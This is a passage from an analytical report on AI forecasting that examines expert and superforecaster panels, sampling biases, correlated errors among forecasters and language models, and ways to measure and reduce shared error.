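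The experiments therefore suggest that priors and general outlook matter a good deal in both camps. The concerned group might share a tendency to trust long arguments about unprecedented events, and the superforecasters might share a tendency to expect continuity, which works well for most short-range geopolitical questions. Either tendency could make a group's errors correlate. The experiments can't show which group is wrong about 2100 or how large those correlations are.

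One reader of the institute's summary doubted that the difference in outlook extended beyond AI. The concerned participants might trust long arguments only on that subject, which would suggest they were attached to a particular conclusion. Another reader suggested that their position forced them to rely on long arguments. Anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point out that nothing like it ever has. To test these ideas, the institute would need to run the same experiment on a different subject.

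The gap also depends on how far ahead the forecasters look. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes within the next thousand years, including extinction and a collapse in human well-being. Much of their disagreement was about how quickly powerful AI would change the world once it existed.

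### Selection, rewards and time

The researchers deliberately chose people who disagreed strongly. The sceptics initially gave existential catastrophe a median probability of 0.1%, well below the 0.38% that superforecasters in the tournament had given for extinction, a narrower category. The concerned group's 25% was about eight times the AI experts' 3%. People with less settled views might be easier to persuade. Scott Alexander, who wrote Astral Codex Ten's review, lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction by AI from 33% to 20–25% after considering the tournament's results. But the tournament had included people with intermediate views, and few of them changed their minds.

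Dropout may also have affected the results. About 51% of the tournament's experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. One reader suggested that the experts who remained were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and therefore to arguments about extinction. In the second project, the institute noticed that the sceptics spent more time on each question and met more deadlines than the worried group. It did not measure personality, so explanations based on personality remain guesses.

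The tournament's rewards are another weakness. Before it began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback comes slowly and good short-term proxies for distant outcomes are hard to find. If humanity survives to 2100, that will favour a forecaster who put the risk at 0.38% over one who put it at 3% by a factor of only 1.03. Paying for persuasive arguments encourages people to argue well, but listeners still have little reason to admit that someone else was right about 2100.

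Participants may also have had too little time. Those in the tournament complained of slow comment threads among anonymous teammates, and one often waited more than a week for a reply. The second project added calls and moderators but the result hardly changed, which weakens this objection. Yet even 80 hours is only two weeks of full-time work, and many of the concerned participants had worked on the subject professionally. Beliefs are also far from certain to change when academics try this method on their own disputes. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% that they had not, and 41% that the answer was complicated.

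Events may persuade people who aren't convinced by arguments. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would affect them more than theory. Superforecasters on LEAP have since raised their forecasts of AI's impact more than the experts have, but someone can come to expect enormous effects from AI without thinking it more likely to kill everyone.

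## Recruiting panels from different backgrounds

The adversarial collaboration used 22 people chosen because they disagreed about risk. The same institute's expert panel, LEAP, recruits hundreds of people by profession and gives them no chance to debate. If economists, computer scientists and policy researchers rely on different evidence, their errors should be less correlated than those of people who all read the same forum.

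### How LEAP found and kept its members

LEAP is the largest panel of this kind. It has 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, most of whom had taken part in the institute's earlier studies. The table uses Murphy and colleagues' counts for the experts.

| Profession | People on the recruiting lists | Share of them who took part | Experts on the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
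| Computer scientists | 719 | 8.5% | 76 |
| AI industry staff | 1,640 | 3.5% | 76 |
| Economists | 773 | 8.5% | 68 |
| Policy researchers | 881 | 10.9% | 119 |

The last column follows the jobs people reported when they joined, and it presumably includes people who came through referrals.

The institute looked for prominent people whom a policymaker might consult. It drew computer scientists from lists of the most-cited authors and the best-reviewed conference papers, and economists from citation rankings, conferences on AI and an established panel of leading economists. Industry staff came from companies with leading AI models or very large investments, and policy researchers came from think tanks. Twelve members had appeared on TIME magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI. The institute also asked recruits to suggest two people they expected to agree with and two they expected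 to disagree with, which led to 172 more invitations. This is a sensible way to find dissenters, but it can only find those the recruits have heard of.

Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, superforecasters $1,000, and members of the public $8 per survey, with extra prizes for accuracy and for well-explained forecasts. Even so, 23% fewer experts completed the second survey than the first, though the next drop was only 4%. 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first survey and the eighth, which took place in spring 2026.

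Murphy and colleagues also checked how many experts had ties to effective altruism. They counted anyone who endorsed the movement, whose employer had received money linked to it, or whose work focused on AI safety or other catastrophic risks. By this broad definition, 14% of the people invited had such ties, but 28% of those who answered did. People with ties were therefore about 2.4 times as likely to respond as people without them. Staff of the top AI companies were less likely to respond. They made up 18% of the people invited but 8% of those who answered.

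The panel, which was meant to look beyond one community, had thus attracted a disproportionate number of people from it. To correct for this, the institute weighted the answers so that the sample matched the invitation lists on profession and seven other characteristics, including age, continent and EA ties. Members with EA ties then counted for 12% of the total, and the main results barely changed.

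This is some of the best evidence available on whether EA ties are associated with unusual forecasts. If all the members with EA ties had given higher forecasts than everyone else, the reweighting would have moved the panel's median from about the 69th percentile of the other members' forecasts to about the 57th, a shift that would have been easy to notice. But the reweighting also doubled the influence of staff from top AI companies, so the two changes could have cancelled out. The definition of EA ties also includes anyone who works on AI safety, so it may hide a smaller group with much more distinctive views.

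### Similar averages, wide disagreement

Murphy and colleagues compared each pair of professions on 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower number clearly meant faster progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about 20 expected by chance alone. Economists weren't noticeably more sceptical than the rest, and industry staff weren't noticeably more optimistic, despite their reputations.

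The professions may still differ somewhat on many questions, because a test with 76 people in each of two groups reliably detects only gaps of about half a standard deviation or more. Many of the 408 comparisons also overlap, because they include several forecasts by the same people about the same outcome.

A record of accurate forecasting made more difference to people's forecasts than their profession did. Superforecasters expected less progress than the experts on 26% of the forecasts and more on 4%. The median superforecaster thought self-driving cars would provide 8% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median expert said 20%. But superforecasters expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in 45% of the sales of newly approved drugs by 2040, compared with the experts' 25%. The public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of the forecasts.

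People within each profession disagreed widely. A quarter of the experts thought AI would assist with at most 9% of American work hours in 2030, and another quarter thought at least 30%. To compare this disagreement with individuals' own uncertainty, the institute fitted a curve to each expert's range of forecasts and pooled the curves. Suppose one expert's forecast centres on 10% and another's on 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. Individual uncertainty contributes a variance of 100. Each central forecast is 10 points from the joint average of 20%, so disagreement contributes another 100, or half of the total. Across all the questions that allowed this calculation, disagreement made up 51% of the variance and individual uncertainty 49%.

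The 51% figure is compatible with almost any correlation between the experts' errors, so it isn't evidence that they are independent. When forecasters' errors have variance s² and correlation r, the variance of their forecasts around the group's average should be about s²(1 − r). If the experts judged their own uncertainty correctly, s² equals the variance they stated. Their disagreement was about as large as that variance, so r would be close to zero, and the average of 339 experts would typically miss by about one-eighteenth as much as a single expert. The panel's large miss on FrontierMath makes that hard to believe. If the experts' real errors are typically twice as large as they think, s² is four times the stated variance, and the same amount of disagreement implies that r is about 0.74. The average of the whole panel would then be about as accurate as the average of 1.4 independent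 forecasters.

### Forecasts of the economy

A second study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), offers a partial check because it asked about growth and jobs and recruited a separate sample. The institute and several universities contacted 4,866 experts between October 2025 and February 2026, but only 121 were in the final sample: 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry and 25 from AI policy. The survey took about eight hours and paid experts $100 an hour. Only two of the economists came from the list of especially well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates. The economists in the final sample were younger and more European as a group than those invited.

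The groups again gave similar forecasts when asked what they expected overall. Every group's median for annual US economic growth up to 2030 was 2.4% or 2.5%. For the late 2040s, economists still forecast 2.5% and the AI specialists forecast 3%.

Karger and colleagues then asked everyone to assume that by 2030 AI would surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Under that assumption, economists expected annual growth of 3.5% in the late 2040s, superforecasters 4%, and AI specialists 5.3%. An economy doubles in 20 years at 3.5% growth and in about 13 at 5.3%. The groups thus disagreed more about powerful AI than their overall forecasts suggested. One reason may be that economists gave this rapid scenario only a 14% chance, so their views of it had little effect on their overall forecasts.

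The gaps between these groups were still small compared with the disagreement within each group. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to it, and less because they disagreed about how quickly AI would improve. Asking a panel only for dates would therefore miss much of its members' disagreement.

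People can get a shared prior from their profession as well as from a movement. Economists who expected AI to have modest effects often argued that new technologies take decades to spread, citing electricity, cars and personal computers. If AI spreads much faster than those did, many of these economists will be wrong for the same reason.

The two studies are also less independent than their samples suggest. The same institute designed both, used some of the same citation rankings and company lists, and described AI progress in nearly the same words. Both studies found that professions differ little, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if an unrelated team had run one of them.

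### Independent confirmation or the same news?

The experts' written explanations suggest that similar answers from four professions amount to fewer than four independent confirmations. Experts who gave high forecasts that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize problem most often cited a January 2025 remark by DeepMind's Demis Hassabis that his company was close to solving one. On the pace of AI progress, one expert extrapolated METR's time horizons to systems that could do weeks or months of work by the late 2020s. If an economist and a computer scientist both rely on Hassabis's remark or both extend METR's chart, their forecasts add little to each other, even though their training differs.

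LEAP adds to this common exposure. Each question comes with background information and past data, often on a chart that members can extend by dragging points. This helps busy people give informed answers, but Murphy and colleagues warn that it makes members less independent and could create "correlated forecasts or echo chambers". Members can also see the results of earlier surveys, so some may move towards the published median. Several members skip questions on which they have inside information. They have good reasons, but the panel loses some of the evidence that other members are least likely to have.

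The experts often drew opposite conclusions from the same events. One thought progress since ChatGPT's release gave no reason to expect rapid progress over the next five years. Another called the years since the release "qualitatively immense" and thought highly autonomous systems might follow. This may be why the professions look so alike on average. People in every profession followed the same news, and each profession included some who were impressed by it and some who weren't.

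Repeated surveys can show how new evidence changes these views. In summer 2025 and spring 2026, LEAP asked how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies, on a scale from 5 to 10 where electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these averages for people who answered both times.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
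| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters halved in nine months without organised debate, whereas four months of argument in the 2022 tournament hardly changed either side's views. This fits the sceptics' prediction that demonstrations would persuade them more than theory. But the two experiments were about catastrophe, where people may be harder to persuade, and the comparison leaves out people who left the panel.

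The shift was much less uniform than it looks from the averages. Between the two surveys, 15% of participants raised their estimate and 11% lowered it by more than a full level. If members had followed the published results, we would expect fewer large moves in opposite directions. The average rose because slightly more people were impressed by the year's events than were disappointed.

The 2026 survey also covered AGI, defined as affordable AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Including the chance that it doesn't happen this century moves the experts' 50% date to the late 2050s. So although many panel members have EA ties, the panel's typical forecast was decades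 later than those of the best-known short-timeline forecasters. The panel answered before METR published its November study of Anthropic.

### The scenario question

One of LEAP's most quoted results did not mean what the institute first reported. The first survey described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI can write prize-worthy novels, outcompete any software engineer and develop new cures for cancer. The survey asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, and the institute's paper of 10 November 2025 reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

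An expected share of votes is not the probability that the scenario will occur. Suppose Lena is certain that in 2030, 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and the rest will choose something slower. She answers 23%. Raj thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone will choose "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. His expected share is also 23%, so he gives the same answer. But Lena sees no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid", while Raj sees a 23% chance.

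The institute used the odd wording because it planned to settle the question by asking the panel itself in 2030. It pays for accuracy, and no official statistic measures the general level of AI progress. One of the paper's authors at first defended calling the answers probabilities, arguing that a crowd's later judgement can serve as a proxy for the truth. Outside critics continued to object, and by 2 December the institute had revised the paper and its online summary to report that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The AGI question in 2026 avoided the problem by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree.

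Critics also objected that the scenarios left no option for people who expected less progress than the slow one describes. In that scenario, by 2030, AI can do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes. The author replied that people who expected less could still choose "slow" as the closest match, and mentioned that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. If readers disagree this much about how ambitious a scenario is, two who give the same answer may not expect the same future.

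This error came from the institute's wording and reporting, so a more varied panel would not have prevented it. The paper had 23 authors at eleven institutions, including Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of AI risk forecasts. Public criticism of a document detailed enough for outsiders to check the exact question led to the correction.

### Paying for opposing arguments

An essay contest lets anyone supply an argument that the organisers may have missed, including people they would not have thought to invite to a panel. In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran its AI Worldviews Contest, which asked for essays that might change its thinking about when AGI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. It received 135 submissions and divided $225,000 among six winners.

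One of the two first prizes went to the economists Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow. They argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term interest rates would be high, because people have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or dead. Rates were low, so they concluded that either such AI would not arrive within about thirty years or investors were badly wrong. The other first prize went to Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, who disputed that human evolution gives us reason to expect AI's abilities to leap suddenly beyond our control. Most of the other winning essays also argued that the risk was lower than many people in the community believed.

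The interest-rate argument is valuable because its evidence doesn't come from benchmarks or time horizons. Investors have money at stake, and most of them have never read an AI forecasting report. But they may not have thought about AGI at all, in which case low rates are weak evidence about when it will arrive.

Open Philanthropy did not say that the contest had changed its estimates. When it announced the winners, it cautioned that the judges did not endorse every argument and had liked some essays for clearly stating conclusions the judges rejected. Under the rules, an essay could win by clarifying a question, even if no judge changed a probability. Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 award to the Forecasting Research Institute for its Persuasion Tournament report, which Open Philanthropy considered the best recent challenge to its own views on AI.

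So the funder was willing to pay for disagreement, which counts against the claim that it rewards only people who share its views. The contest doesn't show how much that disagreement influenced the funder's grants. Entrants also had to hear about the contest and think it worth weeks of work, and the funder itself decided who had made the best case against its assumptions. Halperin has since become a co-author of the institute's study of the economy, which shows how a critic who wins such a prize can soon look like another member of the network on a map of the field.

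### Different jobs, similar outlooks?

LEAP's members vary far more by profession than by country. About two-thirds of the experts who answered the first survey lived in North America, 78% were men and 77% had a postgraduate degree. Reweighting brings the sample closer to the invitation lists, but those lists were 60% North American, 23% European and 14% Asian, leaving 3% for everywhere else. Many of the questions are also about the United States, such as its electricity use and ride-hailing trips. The institute's lists of leading AI companies included Alibaba and DeepSeek, so it did try to reach Chinese developers, but a policy researcher in Nairobi or São Paulo had little chance of an invitation.

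The range of political views is probably wider. The policy researchers came from organisations as different as AI Now, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. Others worked at Epoch AI and the Future of Life Institute, which have closer ties to the communities that critics worry about. But an employer is only a rough guide to a person's politics. The institute matched its public sample to the country's party makeup, but it reweighted the experts using only one measure of outlook, their ties to effective altruism.

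Panels forecasting AI would probably make less correlated errors if their members differed in their priors about how quickly the world changes and in the evidence they trust, though it isn't obvious which differences help. These differences may not match people's politics. A socialist and a libertarian may both expect METR's trend to continue, while two economists with the same politics may disagree about whether AI research can speed itself up. The adversarial collaboration recruited people who differed in their priors and trusted evidence, but it had only 22 participants and chose them by their estimates of risk.

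LEAP's organisers plan to look for "schools of thought", groups of members who give similar answers across many questions, and then read the reasons those members gave. If each school includes people from several professions, as the small differences between professions suggest, a future panel could recruit from each school instead of relying on job titles for variety.

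## How to measure shared error and reduce it

LEAP's search for schools of thought would show which members give similar answers. Finding out whether they also make the same mistakes requires comparing their errors after the questions resolve. On yes-or-no questions, the simplest comparison can make any two people's errors look similar.

### Why unrelated guesses have correlated errors

Suppose Ada and Bo forecast hundreds of events, each as likely to happen as not. Neither knows anything about the events, so both guess at random around 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If we count an event as 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't, each error is the forecast minus the outcome. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25, and each person's guesses have a variance of 0.01. Both people's errors contain the same outcomes but different guesses, so

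correlation of their errors = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.01) = 0.96.

The 0.96 correctly implies that averaging Ada's and Bo's forecasts will hardly reduce the squared error, since neither of them can foresee the events. But it doesn't show that they believe the same things, because they could get the same figure without having any sources in common.

Error correlations on future events therefore combine shared mistakes with shared bad luck. Numerical questions only partly avoid this problem. If a war shut the factories that make most AI chips, forecasters of every background would overestimate the next year's computing power.

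### Comparing pairs on the same questions

Forecasters who answer the same questions face the same chance outcomes. A researcher can therefore compare the error shared by pairs of community members, pairs of outsiders, and mixed pairs. If pairs of members share more error than mixed pairs do, the outcomes alone can't explain the difference.

Even this comparison can mislead if one group's guesses are noisier. Suppose everyone guesses independently, but Ada's group guesses as noisily as she does and another group's guesses have a standard deviation of 20 points. The error correlation is then 0.96 within Ada's group, 0.86 within the other and 0.91 between them. The covariance, which is the correlation before we divide by the size of the errors, is a safer measure here because it is 0.25 in all three cases. The groups should also be about equally accurate, because well-informed forecasters foresee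 more of the outcomes and so share less error from surprises.

Another approach is to compare how often models give the same wrong answer with how often they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair answered wrongly. With three wrong options, two models picking at random would agree a third of the time. Across pairs of 71 models, the average was 60%, and more accurate models agreed more often. But high agreement can come from misleading questions as well as from similarities between the models. If one wrong option is much more tempting than the others, and each model independently picks it 70% of the time, the pair will agree 54% of the time.

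### Bias, information and noise

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) separates three influences on a forecast's accuracy. It illustrates them with forecasters who predict the chance that a fair coin tossed twice will land heads both times. With no other information, the right answer is 25%. Someone who learns the first toss will say 50% after heads and 0% after tails, and this variation reflects *information*. Someone who mistakenly relies on an unrelated toss will give the same two answers equally often, but the variation is *noise* because it has nothing to do with the outcome. Someone who thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36%, which is too high because of *bias*.

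Real forecasts mix all three. To separate them, the model imagines that all the signals relevant to an event, past and future, add up to a hidden total, and that the event happens if the total is above zero. Each forecaster has their own reading of that total. If we scale the hidden total to have a variance of 1, then

- bias = average reading − average hidden total
- information = covariance of the reading with the hidden total
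- noise = variance of the reading − information.

The model needs forecasts of many events to estimate these separately. It assumes that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise, since otherwise they would correct for them.

The model also estimates how strongly forecasters' readings covary within each group and between groups. Satopää and his co-authors point out that this covariance can come from shared information or shared misconceptions, and they don't try to separate the two. But we can sometimes calculate a minimum for the shared noise. If two people each have information of 0.3, valid evidence can account for at most 0.3 of the covariance between their readings. If the covariance is 0.5, at least 0.2 must come from noise they share, such as a misleading chart. A covariance below 0.3 wouldn't rule out shared noise, because the two people might share little evidence and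 a lot of noise.

Satopää and colleagues applied the model to geopolitical forecasts that Tetlock's Good Judgment Project collected between 2011 and 2015. They recoded the questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo, which gave bias a consistent direction. Most groups overestimated the probability of change. Questions about AI could be coded so that "yes" always means faster progress. The bias estimate would then measure the directional error that critics allege.

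Noise was the largest source of error in these tournaments. Eliminating it would have cut the Brier score (lower is better) by about half, while eliminating bias or supplying full information would each have cut it by roughly a quarter. A companion paper, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues), reports that simple averaging helps almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and more complex methods also reduce bias and extract more information. Simply averaging AI forecasts would therefore leave most of any shared bias in place.

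The model assumes that questions are independent, which suits AI questions badly. The assumption was roughly true of a tournament with questions about bond yields, Ebola and the Syrian civil war. Satopää and his co-authors found in simulations that moderate dependence did little harm, but warned that questions driven by one underlying process, such as the state of the economy, would need a different version of the model. Many AI questions also depend on one process, since a single better AI system can raise scores on a dozen benchmarks.

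### What the language-model study found

Spiro found a mean error correlation of 0.77 among three language models on 568 Metaculus questions. This figure has the same weakness as Ada and Bo's 0.96, because Spiro did not correct it for the shared outcomes. Leaving out 154 questions whose outcomes the models might have seen in training gave a correlation of 0.78, but the three models still shared the outcomes of the remaining questions.

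The study's figures allow a rough correction for luck. The models' errors had an average variance of about 0.16, of which a typical pair shared about 0.125. The Metaculus crowd's average squared error on the same questions was 0.084. If the crowd missed only what nobody could have foreseen, subtracting 0.084 from both model figures leaves about 0.04 of shared variance out of 0.08, a correlation of about 0.5. If the crowd also made avoidable mistakes, less of the error was luck, and the corrected correlation lies between 0.5 and the uncorrected 0.77. Luck explains part of the correlation but probably not most of it. Even at a correlation of 0.5, three models would be worth only 1.5 independent ones.

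Spiro also tested whether the models' bias had spread to people. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the crowd's forecasts moved slightly towards the models' answers by the following February. After Spiro adjusted for the crowd's movement towards the truth, the remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The test had a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size, and Spiro calculates that a reliable test would need about 500 questions.

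The timing makes the result even less informative. In February 2023 nobody could have consulted the three models in the study, because their developers had not yet released them. At most, the test could have detected the influence of the first version of ChatGPT, and only if its answers were similar to those of the three models. The result provides almost no evidence about forecasters who use language models every day in 2026.

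Before ChatGPT was released, the crowd tended to overestimate the same kinds of event as the models, with a correlation of 0.87 across five subject categories. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from what people had written. Five categories are too few to establish that. If it is true, a forecaster who asks a model for a second opinion may get a version of the common view.

### Language models as a common source

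Forecasters who have never met may now ask the same model to find evidence, criticise a draft or supply a probability. Language models drafted most of the RAND review of AGI forecasting, for example. Asking several models may not add much variety. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) compared five models on 113 Metaculus questions and found that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave very similar forecasts. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate, but it disagreed with the others more often, and removing it from the best combination of models reduced accuracy more than removing any other model. The researchers work for a forecasting company. They measured how similar the forecasts were, not how similar the errors were, and gave no margins of error.

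Evidence from questions about existing facts is easier to interpret, because luck plays no part in the answer. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 15 models 529 problems requiring rough numerical estimates and collected 2.51 million answers before letting any models communicate. Each model tended to repeat its own mistakes, so thirty answers from one model were worth about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging those thirty answers typically reduced the error by 1.7%. If the errors had been independent and centred on the truth, averaging would have reduced it by at least 74%.

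Switching between models helped only a little. Errors in answers from two different models had a correlation of 0.59, which would make thirty such answers worth about 1.7 independent ones. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others, so mixing families guarantees little extra variety. The models were small, and larger ones might behave differently, but Kim and his co-authors found that more accurate models share more errors, which gives no reason to expect greater variety.

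Fortuna and Bertalanič then let the models see one another's answers and revise their own over three rounds. The spread of answers within a team fell by 93%, but the shared error hardly changed, so the models reached a consensus that was about as wrong as their first answers.

### A test for AI forecasters

To test whether the effective altruist and rationalist communities share forecasting errors because of their membership, a study would need to separate membership from expectations about AI. It would need four groups: members with short AI timelines, members with longer ones, and outsiders of both kinds. Thirty people per group would make 120 participants. They should all answer the same questions, because people who choose their own tend to pick subjects they know.

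The study should also record which data each person used. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, model the correlation between judges and find that it depends heavily on how correlated the judges' cues are. Two forecasters who have never met and who use different METR charts could therefore make similar errors, because the charts are related.

Finding enough questions is harder than finding enough forecasters. The formula for the effective number of forecasters also applies to questions. If a group's errors on 200 questions have an average correlation of only 0.05, those questions measure the group's directional error no more precisely than 18 independent ones would. That is enough to detect a directional error only if it is large, about two-thirds the size of the typical error. A better design would spread the 200 questions over 40 topics, including benchmarks, robotics,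 wages, chip supply, medicine and public opinion. If errors correlate at 0.3 within each topic and not at all between topics, the 200 questions are equivalent to about 91 independent ones. The Good Judgment comparisons used between 87 and 191 questions.

The organisers should say in advance which results would confirm or refute the claim of correlated errors. For example, they could treat it as confirmed if pairs of members have an error correlation at least 0.2 higher than both mixed pairs and pairs of outsiders, with confidence intervals that exclude zero. They could treat it as refuted if the confidence intervals exclude any difference above 0.1. With 16 forecasters, a rise in correlation from 0.3 to 0.5 reduces the effective number of independent forecasters from 2.9 to 1.9, so a difference of 0.2 would matter in practice.

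| Pattern of errors, in groups of similar accuracy | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Members' errors are more alike than other people's, whatever their timelines | The critics are right that the community shares errors |
| People with short timelines err alike, inside the community and outside it | Expectations about AI matter more than membership |
| People who use the same data err alike, and membership adds nothing | The problem is common data |
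| All pairs err about equally alike | Everyone shares the same evidence or bad luck, so the charge against this community fails |

The direction of the shared error needs a separate test. Critics are right about the direction only if members overestimate progress, on average across the topics, by more than chance would explain.

LEAP is the most suitable existing source. It repeatedly surveys the same experts, asks them all the same questions, and has recorded their professions and ties to effective altruism. It mainly lacks resolved questions, but more will resolve over time. The 2022 Persuasion Tournament recorded who had attended effective altruist meetups, but only 38 of its questions had resolved by 2025, and many were not about AI. AI Digest's 2025 survey collected forecasts and timelines from hundreds of people but had only seven numerical questions with outcomes. Metaculus has far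 more questions, but its users choose which ones to answer, and many don't disclose their affiliations. The Good Judgment data are public and would be useful for checking the method before anyone applies it to AI. All these tests need individual forecasts, because published medians don't show each person's errors.

Short-range questions can't settle whether forecasts for 2040 share an error. AI forecasting specialists surveyed for *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) ranked validating partly unresolved forecasts among the field's highest priorities. A partial solution is to ask forecasters which near-term results their long-range forecasts imply, then score those predictions.

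### Discussion, disclosure and missing inputs

Asking people for private estimates before they talk preserves evidence that an information cascade would hide. In experiments that Fortuna and Bertalanič cite, social influence made people's estimates converge without making them more accurate. But discussion can also help. The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned some forecasters to teams that debated their predictions. Among people with training in probability, teams did better, with an average Brier score of 0.14 compared with 0.19 for individuals. Satopää and his co-authors found that the teams' forecasts had less bias and noise, and more information.

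The project had warned its teams about groupthink and told them to take opposing arguments seriously, so an ordinary office conversation may not work as well. A sensible procedure is to record private estimates, hold the discussion, and publish the forecasts from before and after it. But private estimates don't protect against errors that people bring to the discussion.

Disclosing sources helps readers avoid counting the same evidence twice, though it doesn't make any individual forecast more accurate. Forecasters could name the people they defer to, their main datasets and any language model they consulted. Nobody seems to have tested whether such labels improve readers' judgement. In the neighbouring field of alignment research, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes four levels of disclosure, so that researchers can still protect dangerous or commercially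 confidential details. In a pilot check of ten papers, Navaie found that nine discussed their remaining risks or uncertainties, but only one met the standard for transparency and none cited independent verification of its central claim. The sample was small and coded by one person, but it suggests that researchers admit uncertainty more often than they let others check their work.

Forecasters can also repeat a calculation without one input. If a model's median AGI date moves from 2032 to 2040 without METR's time horizons, readers know how much the date depends on METR's choice of tasks. Groups can do the same by leaving out forecasters who relied mainly on one source.

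Removing inputs one at a time can hide a dependence on several related inputs. When Aitchison and his co-authors dropped either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro from their best combination, it lost less than 0.1 points on a scale where perfect foresight earns 100. The two models were nearly interchangeable, so either could make up for the other's absence. Likewise, a forecast might barely change without METR's time horizons because METR's estimate of research speed-up takes their place. Removing everything from METR at once would better show how much the forecast depends on METR.

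Questions written by outsiders can expose errors that a community's own questions miss. Sceptics might ask about robot sales, productivity or how often companies abandon AI projects, subjects that AI Digest's coding-heavy 2025 survey didn't cover. They could also choose questions on which they expect AI to disappoint. The organisers could let each side write half the questions, agree on the scoring rules beforehand and report the two sets of results separately. Nobody appears to have tried this on a large scale, so the case for it rests on the gaps in earlier surveys.

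### Giving each cluster a vote

Organisers can also change how much each forecast counts. Suppose a panel has 16 insiders whose errors have a correlation of 0.6, and 4 outsiders whose errors have a correlation of 0.2. Everyone's typical error is 10 years, nobody leans early or late, and the two groups' errors are uncorrelated with each other. From the variance formula,

variance of the insiders' mean = 100 × (0.6 + 0.4/16) = 62.5

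variance of the outsiders' mean = 100 × (0.2 + 0.8/4) = 40.

If every person has equal weight, the insiders supply 80% of the final average and the outsiders 20%. The variance is then 0.8² × 62.5 + 0.2² × 40 = 41.6, which gives a standard error of 6.4 years. The average of the four outsiders alone has a slightly lower standard error, 6.3 years. If each group has half the weight, so that each outsider counts four times as much as each insider, the variance falls to 0.5² × 62.5 + 0.5² × 40 = 25.6 and the standard error to 5.1 years.

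*Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) shows that when clusters of experts are independent, the best combination is a weighted average of the clusters' averages. Here the best weights are 39% for the insiders and 61% for the outsiders, but they lower the standard error only slightly compared with equal weights, to 4.9 years.

Equal group weighting stops helping if the outsiders are much less accurate than the insiders, which in this example means a typical error above 17 years. At 20 years, equal weight per group gives a standard error of 7.5 years, compared with 6.8 for equal weight per person. Group weighting can also fail if the outsiders lean one way. If their forecasts have a typical spread of 10 years around a date that is 10 years too late, the panel's typical miss is 7.1 years with equal weight per group and 6.8 with equal weight per person. This matters for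 AI because outsiders have often predicted too little progress on benchmarks. If the insiders leaned 10 years early, though, equal group weights would cancel the two leans.

Weighting the groups equally also helps less if they share errors. With a correlation of 0.3 between any insider's error and any outsider's, it reduces the standard error by 0.8 years instead of 1.4. Forecasters from every profession on LEAP underestimated progress on FrontierMath, so clusters of AI forecasters are unlikely to be fully independent.

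Someone also has to decide who belongs in which group. Grouping forecasters by employer or funder works poorly if their errors depend more on data sources or timelines, and forecasters could describe themselves as outsiders to gain influence. In this example, dividing forecasters unnecessarily adds little error. If any two of the 20 people's errors had the same correlation of 0.2, the standard error would be 4.9 years with equal weight per person and 5.1 years with equal weight per group.

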